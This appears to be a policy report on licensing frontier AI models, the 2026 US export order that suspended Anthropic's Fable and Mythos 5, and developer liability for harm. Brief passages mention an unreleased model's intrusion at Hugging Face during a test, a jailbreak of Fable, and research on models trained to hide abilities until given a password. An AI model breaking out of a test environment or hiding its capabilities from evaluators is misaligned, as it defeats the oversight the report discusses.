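1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much computing it intends to use. Only models above 10^26 operations normally go further.
2. **Permission to train.** The developer describes the model, its training schedule, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and outside experts checks all this before training starts.
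3. **Training.** Officials compare the model's actual abilities with the predictions. Meanwhile the two sides agree what the model will have to satisfy before release and which experiments would show it.
4. **Proof.** The developer runs the experiments. Officials get full access to the model, repeat a sample of the tests and can add their own.
5. **Release and after.** The licence specifies how the developer may deploy the model. Officials keep inspecting, and can suspend or revoke the licence.

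The predictions are the most original part. Suppose a developer expects its half-trained model to solve 40% to 50% of a set of hacking problems, and it solves 70%. Officials can see that the company doesn't understand its own model, even if they don't know what score is dangerous, and the board can demand better security or pause the run. Developers have a reason to predict accurately, because predicting too low risks a pause and predicting too high means paying for security they don't need.

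*Certified Safe* grades twelve difficulties with the scheme and rates five as "deep", meaning that the scheme can't succeed without a lot more work on them. These include writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, and catching a company that secretly uses an unapproved model internally. Another is the compute threshold, which would have let most of 2026's Claude models skip the process unless officials used an exception for unusual designs.

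### From licences to tests nobody has to pass

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that the company supported licensing requirements of the kind common in other high-risk industries. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments would need safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards. They considered enforcing them by licensing the release of frontier models and possibly their development too. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework that would have required developers to hold a licence, conditional on testing models before release and reporting incidents.

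The same two senators asked for less when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight, which would cover licensing requirements. A draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections with almost identical titles on an "obligation to participate" and an evaluation program.

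OpenAI has also retreated from licensing. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would eventually require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. The evaluation would still have some value, because a company would find it embarrassing to release a model against official advice, and a court might later hold the advice against the company.

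In the same month Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would let an agency do more. Possible remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes a violation, and restrictions on models already in use. Under the options in the framework, a developer wouldn't have to wait for approval, although people often describe these powers as licensing. The burden of proof would stay with the government, because the agency would have to identify a violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and under one option it would then have to go to court.

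Congress had not settled on any of these by the autumn. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These powers could amount to a licence if the company has to satisfy the secretary, or to something much weaker if the secretary has to prove that the model is unsafe. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill at the time (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks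 to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

### When the tester is late

OpenAI's plan would give CAISI a legal deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the plan's title, points out that the requirement would then constrain developers least when CAISI has the most work.

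Suppose the law gives CAISI 30 days to test a model before the developer may release it, and CAISI can finish one evaluation every 15 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two in time and the other three can be released untested. If developers had to wait for their evaluations to finish, the last would wait 75 days.

This matters more for a true licence than for OpenAI's plan, under which CAISI can't refuse. A licence with automatic approval at the deadline works as a form of notification, because the company no longer has to convince anybody. The company also has a reason to submit its model at a busy time and answer questions slowly, unless the clock stops while officials wait for its answers.

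American drug law once approved new drugs automatically if the regulator didn't object in time. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In the early 1960s the FDA's Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market partly by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Congress then gave the agency 180 days and ended automatic approval.

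Without a deadline, an agency that is short of money or dislikes a company can block a model by never finishing its review. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, which seems right, especially if the developer can go to court when the extension runs out. More money would also help. A House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the main shortage to be experts, whom developers can pay far more.

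### Training, internal use or release?

Most of these American proposals focus on release. The Risk Evaluation Act defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion had never left OpenAI's custody in that sense. If the bill had been law, the Department of Energy might have known about the model, but OpenAI wouldn't have needed the department's permission to run the test.

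Older licences apply before anything is sold. A drug company needs permission before it first gives a compound to a volunteer, and a reactor's owner needs it before loading fuel, because the test itself can hurt people. Testing frontier AI can now hurt people too, so a licence that applies only at release would leave out the permission to test that drug companies need.

Officials could instead require developers to get permission before training a model. This is the earliest point to require it, and it would let officials check security before there is a valuable model to steal. But nobody knows at that stage what the model will be able to do, so officials would have to rely on predictions and might hold up a lot of harmless research.

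Requiring permission for internal use would be more precise but harder to define. Internal use covers both a model that summarizes meeting notes and hundreds of agents rewriting the company's research code. A law could require permission the first time a highly capable model acts, without a person approving each step, on systems that could reach the internet. Officials would then approve the conditions of the test, such as how the company isolates and monitors the agents, before anyone knew whether the model was safe to sell. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally".

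A licence for internal use might not have prevented the intrusion, because an official who read OpenAI's plan for isolating its agents would probably have approved it. The licence would have helped only if somebody had tried to break out of the test environment before it was granted. A company could also easily evade the requirement, because it can copy a model and start using it without any outsider noticing. *Certified Safe* relies partly on whistleblowers to catch this, but American law protects them only in some cases.

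A licence would probably work best if developers had to notify the regulator before training, get permission before risky tests or internal use, and get a second decision at release. The later decisions could reuse most of the evidence from the earlier ones, which would limit the paperwork.

### China's filing system

China already requires companies to get something close to permission. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators can test the service themselves, and in practice the company waits for them to accept the filing before it launches. Hadfield classes China's rules for algorithms and chatbots as registration, and the official term is "filing", but the process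 is less automatic than either word implies.

A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, including content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier.

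China requires permission for hundreds of AI services and has not stopped its industry, which is evidence against the claim that any approval rule would be unworkable. But its tests mostly cover what a model writes. That is much easier to check than whether a model can take over a computer network, because the government decides which answers are acceptable. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They would also not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which an unreleased model carried out during a test.

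### Objections to licensing

The most obvious drawback of a licence is delay. A model that waits three months for approval can't help anyone during that time, including people who would use it to fix security flaws, and foreign competitors may catch up. *Certified Safe* proposes shortening the wait by having officials and the developer plan the tests while the model is still training, but it still lists the effect on America's lead as a deep problem. Regulators could save more time by reviewing only models that are clearly more capable than those already approved, so that small updates could go ahead without review.

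A licence could also protect the biggest companies from new competitors. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. *Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem, since anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can pay for an application. That is true only while the threshold is updated as the technology improves. If an application costs $5 million, it adds 5% to a $100 million training run. If efficiency keeps improving about sixfold a year, training the same model two years later would cost less than the application. The government would then have to change the threshold or subsidize smaller applicants.

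The hardest objection to answer is that safety tests are weak. If nobody can show that a model is safe, a licensing office has to either refuse every application or approve models on evidence it knows is poor. Refusing every application would please people who want a pause, but not most supporters of licensing. Approving models on poor evidence might do harm by making customers less careful. Companies can also cheat on tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and researchers have shown that a developer could similarly train a model to hide its abilities until it receives a password.

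Supporters can reply that many useful conditions don't require anyone to predict a model's behaviour. Officials can check whether a company protects its model weights, isolates its tests, monitors its agents and can shut them down. An early licence should probably consist mostly of conditions like these, with more requirements for the model itself as tests improve. It would certify that the developer had taken precautions, and officials shouldn't present it as proof that the model was safe.

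The developers may also end up writing the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the companies it measures to develop ways of measuring AI's progress towards improving itself. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous, even if the law looks neutral. Some cooperation is unavoidable, because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and leaving the final version to the government. Khan adds that with about five frontier developers to assess, officials could do the work themselves instead of relying on an industry of private assessors.

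Finally, a government could refuse licences for bad reasons, and China's filing rules are openly a tool of political control. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, published after that order, opposes an AI licensing agency but argues that secret, unexplained orders are worse. It calls on Congress to write clear standards and transparent procedures. Anthropic's framework includes several protections of this kind. The agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and might need a court's approval for any penalty.

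Under these limits, the agency couldn't act if its own testers found a serious danger that a qualified independent evaluator had missed, because its own view of the risk isn't on the list. A better compromise would let the agency use its own evidence but require it to publish its reasons, as far as security allows, and defend them before a judge within a few weeks.

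## What happened when the US government began approving model releases?

Congress has never passed a licensing law for frontier AI, but in June and July 2026 two American developers held back their newest models until the government let them go ahead. Anthropic waited because the Commerce Department had ordered it to get an export licence, and OpenAI waited because officials asked it to.

### From Mythos to an executive order

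In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. At first the company gave it only to selected companies and agencies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own software. Access to the model has been contentious ever since, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

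President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the text of the order, tells the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would also get early access.

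The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they have it before the public does, so a public release could come much later than 30 days after the government first sees a model. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens wouldn't qualify.

According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which the president dropped after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China. The final order states that it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a major developer could decline to take part in a voluntary scheme.

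### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after publicly releasing Fable 5, a less powerful relative of its new Mythos 5 model, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick didn't explain why the restriction was needed but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in its later lawsuit for the government's records.

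The letter didn't restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the ban also covered the company's own foreign engineers. By midnight, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

Nationality is a poor guide to who might misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access to it.

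Some critics said the letter contradicted the executive order that Trump had signed ten days earlier. That seems fair as a political criticism, but the order rules out only a licensing power created by its own section on frontier models. It does not affect the powers that departments already have under other laws, and Lutnick used one of those.

### How an "is informed" letter works

An American agency that wants to make a new rule usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them, which can take many months. Under export law, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by writing privately to one company to inform it that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform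 Act of 2018 from the statute that usually governs rulemaking and court review.

Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A typical letter concerns specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programmes, whereas this one covered nearly everyone on Earth.

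The rule that Lutnick cited was also an odd basis for his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick's letter covered all foreign nationals and didn't identify any military-intelligence use. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems more relevant.

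### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa asks Fable to find a bug in some code. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If Anthropic gave the engineer a copy of the model's weights, it would probably have released the technology. But the engineer sees only an answer on a screen, and the weights stay on the company's servers.

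Past practice mostly supports the view that nothing has been exported. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

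Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away much of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train a copy on the model's answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese companies doing this. According to the Harvard essay, the argument would probably fail, because object code doesn't become a controlled release just because someone might reconstruct the program from it.

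*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that the model's answers are themselves the export. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A working attack program might therefore be covered, but a summary of a contract wouldn't be. This theory supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters can't separate the dangerous answers from the rest. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

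So an ordinary answer probably isn't an export, but no court has ruled on this. The company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned.

### What was wrong with Fable?

The government acted after an Amazon researcher found a "jailbreak" (a way around Fable's safeguards) and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The two sides disagree about almost everything after that.

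David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. On his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a demonstration the company had seen, in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

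Outsiders can't settle this because the government never published its evidence. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its broader objection is strong. No developer can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would stop almost every release. The government needed to explain why this jailbreak was worse than others, or at least which kinds of jailbreak justify a recall.

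### Access returns in stages

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter in which Lutnick credited "significant progress". Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. Lutnick didn't elaborate in the letter, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had promised to cooperate on testing or to wait for permission in future.

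Fable stayed unavailable for a few more days, although it was the weaker model with the stronger safeguards. This might make sense if officials worried most about open public access. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

America's allies had little say in this. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later.

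### When a request works like an order

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. Instead it released a preview to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" on Twitter. Altman had told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

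Nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, but they may not have needed to. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had also received a request, and the export order came after Anthropic refused.

OpenAI's public launch came 13 days after its preview, and Fable's users lost the model for 19 days. If each day without a full release cost a developer the same amount, and delay were the only cost, complying would be cheaper only when the chance of a similar ban was above about 68% (13 ÷ 19). But a recall costs more per day than a late launch, because customers have already built the model into their products. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to about 23%. A developer also can't know that a ban will last only 19 days, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties. A sensible board could easily decide to wait for approval even if it thought the government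 would probably lose in court.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues on these grounds that the scheme was "voluntary" in name only. This seems right in practice for OpenAI, although the company may also have shared some of the government's concerns. Unlike a licence applicant, however, a company that gives in to a request has no formal decision to appeal.

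### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was ready by the start of August. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The administration had no plans to show it to anyone else.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. The framework reportedly applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and leaves out open-weight models, but it doesn't clearly define "closed" or "advanced". During a 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log every use and restrict its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model, so it isn't clear who makes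 the final decision.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Protect Democracy had already requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued four agencies. The group also wanted to know the framework's legal basis and which trusted partners the government had approved.

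The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list that came with the refusal. The framework is seven pages long. The government cited an unreleased 24 May draft of an executive order on AI security as the legal basis. Trump signed the final version nine days later.

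The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. Officials seem to have worked from confidential customer lists submitted by the companies, which fits Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the screening continued long after Fable and GPT-5.6 had reached the public.

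The government is withholding the framework mainly under an exemption for classified information. In August, however, an unnamed White House official suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified and that the administration didn't want to broadcast it. Officials may have classified it later. As of the start of December, the government's last known answer was its October refusal, and no court was known to have ruled on it.

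The government can reasonably keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests and foreign governments could learn what worries American officials. But it could publish the deadlines, the name of the person who decides and how to challenge a decision without revealing any test questions.

### The case for what the government did

The best thing about the June order was its speed. Officials believed that a widely available model had a dangerous flaw, and within hours of their letter nobody could use it. By December, the EU's AI Office, which has written legal powers to withdraw a model, had not opened formal proceedings over break-ins that became public in the summer. If the jailbreak was as bad as Sacks said, a slower, more careful process might have been much worse than this crude order.

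The government also relaxed the order in a sensible sequence. Organizations that could use Mythos to repair important systems got it back before the general public got Fable. The pressure may also have improved safety, since Forlini reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration's approach, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

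The power to recall a model depends on the developer controlling the only copies. Anthropic could switch Fable off because it ran on servers the company controlled. An order to recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded would achieve much less.

### Favouritism and the Pentagon dispute

The background to the case against is a dispute between Anthropic and the government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the military from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before given to an American firm. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government also banned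 defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

In April, an appeals court refused to pause the designation while a separate case went ahead. But on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling.

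People had good reason to wonder whether the June order continued the government's earlier treatment of Anthropic, although Lin's decision was not about export controls and Lutnick runs a different department. The government had no reported plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

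There is also evidence that the government had no vendetta against Anthropic. It lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and it also asked OpenAI, which had signed its own deal with the Pentagon, to hold back a model. The government might have treated Anthropic more harshly because Anthropic refused a request that OpenAI accepted. But a biased government could have acted the same way as a fair one, and without published criteria nobody can tell whether this one was biased.

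Choosing the trusted partners also gives officials a lot of commercial power. If two security companies compete for the same clients and only one gets the strongest hacking model a month early, that company can find and fix problems its rival can't. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. There is no sign that this has happened, but the public would have no way of finding out if it did.

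Secret rules cause trouble even when officials are honest. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that they favour the large companies that have read them. The executive order lets a start-up that wasn't at the August meeting ask the government whether its model is covered, but the start-up can't plan its security, staffing or launch date around requirements it hasn't seen. Anthropic had a more basic problem in June. It couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, and the letter gave it no time to find a way.

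### Lessons for a licensing statute

The United States got a form of licensing under an administration that had promised not to create one. Another government frightened by a model will probably also use whatever law is available. Congress can't easily prevent this by declining to pass a licensing act, so the choice in an emergency may be between a power with written limits and one without them. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want Congress to set standards and a process.

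Such a statute would need to account for orders that last only a short time. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and Commerce lifted them a week after Legion sued. A right to a court hearing within a few weeks would not have helped. Congress could require the government to explain its reasons to the company when it issues an order, and let a judge rule on the order's legality even after it ends. Otherwise officials can impose a ban, win concessions and withdraw the ban before they have to defend it.

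GPT-5.6 got its clearance 12 days after the preview began. This is only weak evidence that approval needn't take months, because officials haven't said what they checked. Both companies also cooperated once the government made its wishes clear. A developer that kept its model online and went straight to court would have tested the system much harder.

It is also unclear whether the reviews made anyone safer. The last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, five days after OpenAI reportedly received approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models officials had just cleared, carried out a small part of the intrusion. Nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows whether the reviewers missed a warning sign or never asked about the company's internal tests.

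## When must a developer pay for harm its models cause?

Government reviewers try to stop dangerous models before release. If they miss a problem, or never review the model, the people who get hurt can sue. American courts are handling most of these suits under negligence and product liability, which judges developed in cases about tugboats, cars and medicines. Judges have so far made few rulings on how either applies to AI.

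Suppose Dana wakes up with a numb arm and asks a health app whether she needs a hospital. A start-up built the app on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. The app replies that she probably slept on the arm and can see a doctor on Monday. But she is having a stroke, and the delay leaves her partly paralysed. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a similar claim by a Florida pastor, who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

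### Dana's negligence claim

Dana has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her damage.

A company generally has a **duty** to take reasonable care towards people it could foreseeably injure. American courts have applied this to manufacturers since a 1916 case about a car with a defective wheel, even when the injured person bought the product from someone else. So it probably doesn't matter that Dana's contract is with the start-up. People hurt by another user have a harder case, because the law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crime. OpenAI is being sued over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable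 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

**Breach.** A well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand treats a company as careless if it skips a precaution when

cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a filter that tells users with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance would cost $2 million a year and prevent three injuries like Dana's, each causing $4 million in harm. The developer should have installed it. The real calculation is much harder, because the filter might also send thousands of healthy people to emergency rooms, and a general-purpose model needs precautions for law, chemistry and tax as well as medicine. Although the developer can't predict the exact words of an answer, Dana only has to show that it could foresee the general kind of harm, and bad medical advice is easy to foresee.

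**Causation.** Dana has to show that a better answer would probably have saved her from paralysis. If prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of recovery, she loses under the traditional rule, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance. In most states, a jury could also reduce her damages because she chose to rely on an app.

If the start-up instructed the model to reassure users, the developer will blame the start-up. Dana's expert could put her question to the model again, but the model might answer correctly 96 times out of 100. The expert would need the original logs and instructions to find out why Dana got a wrong answer.

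Courts have often treated a suicide or a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have expected it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) prefer the approach taken to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. They think AI companies should also stay responsible when other people misuse their systems.

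Paralysis clearly counts as damage in a negligence claim. Courts are more reluctant to compensate people in negligence for purely financial losses, so a model that gives bad tax advice could cost thousands of people money and leave few of them with a strong claim.

### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence

No statute specifies how carefully a developer should test a chatbot for medical errors. Juries often look at what the rest of the industry does, but a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues discuss, a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't carry one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo, so reasonable care required it.

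An AI developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors skip the same test. Dana's lawyers could also point to voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already have legal force, because they help show what a reasonable developer would do.

A developer's own safety framework can be evidence of what precautions were reasonable. If a developer wrote that it would test every model for dangerous medical advice and then didn't, a jury could infer that the developer thought the test was reasonable. The inference isn't conclusive, because companies can promise more than the law requires.

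According to PPC Land (2026), Florida's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation for GPT-4o to about a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google announcement. The complaint contrasts this with the extensive evaluation that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for high-risk systems. These are allegations, and OpenAI may be able to show that its framework allowed the shortened evaluation.

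The frameworks that SB 53 requires cover catastrophic risks, so they are less useful to someone like Dana. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. That seems right if the developer did what it said it would do, but a detailed record hurts a developer that didn't.

### Dana's product liability claim

Product liability would let Dana base her claim on the product instead of the company's behaviour. In its strict form, she wins if a defect caused her injury, even if the developer was careful.

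Dana could first claim that the design was defective. Many courts would expect her to identify a safer design that the company could have used, but in California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Dana could propose the same model with the stroke filter as the safer design. The developer would reply that changing a general-purpose model can make it worse at other things. The jury would then have to weigh the harm from one terrible answer against the benefits of millions of useful ones.

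It's easier to show that a model had a fault when the developer has already identified it. PPC Land reports that OpenAI admitted in 2025 that GPT-4o had become too supportive of users and that its answers were "disingenuous". A plaintiff who blames a death on that flattery doesn't need an expert to find the fault.

Dana could also claim that the developer failed to warn her. A line under the chat box saying that the model makes mistakes may not be enough if the developer knew that the model often missed strokes. If the developer never communicated with Dana, though, it could argue that it warned the start-up and reasonably expected the start-up to pass the warning on.

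Both claims depend on the model or the app being a product, and that is the main point in dispute in the current cases.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court held that product liability didn't apply to the book's contents. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them more like instruments. Dana's health app resembles both, since it gives her information but also takes in her symptoms and produces an answer for her alone.

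In the best-known chatbot ruling, Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025 to dismiss most of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that his conversations with a character from *Game of Thrones* had contributed to his death.

According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), Conway accepted that courts don't generally treat ideas or expressions as products. But she held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a court treated the Lyft app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone. She also let the failure-to-warn claim go ahead, because Garcia said she would have kept her son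 off the app if she had known the dangers.

The line between design and expression is easy to draw for some features. An app that doesn't check a child's age has a design problem whatever its characters say. The line is harder to draw for the answers themselves, because a developer designs a language model mainly by changing what it is likely to write. If the developer trained it to agree with users, and it agrees with a suicidal user, the alleged defect is in both the design and the words. Dana has the same problem, because she can call the missing filter a design defect and the developer can say her complaint is really about bad information.

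Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing power to Character's app. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google a component manufacturer, like a company that makes brakes for someone else's car. A component manufacturer can be liable if its component was defective, or if it was substantially involved in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective. On this reasoning, a frontier developer that only sold Dana's start-up access to a sound model would be fairly safe from liability, but one whose engineers helped to build the app might not be.

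Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Conway hadn't found that it had, since a judge at that stage of a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the facts could look quite different once both sides produced evidence. The parties settled before then, in January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms.

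### Is the output protected speech?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. It compared its app to Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, which plaintiffs had unsuccessfully blamed for suicides. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a "mountain" of precedent for dismissing such suits against media companies.

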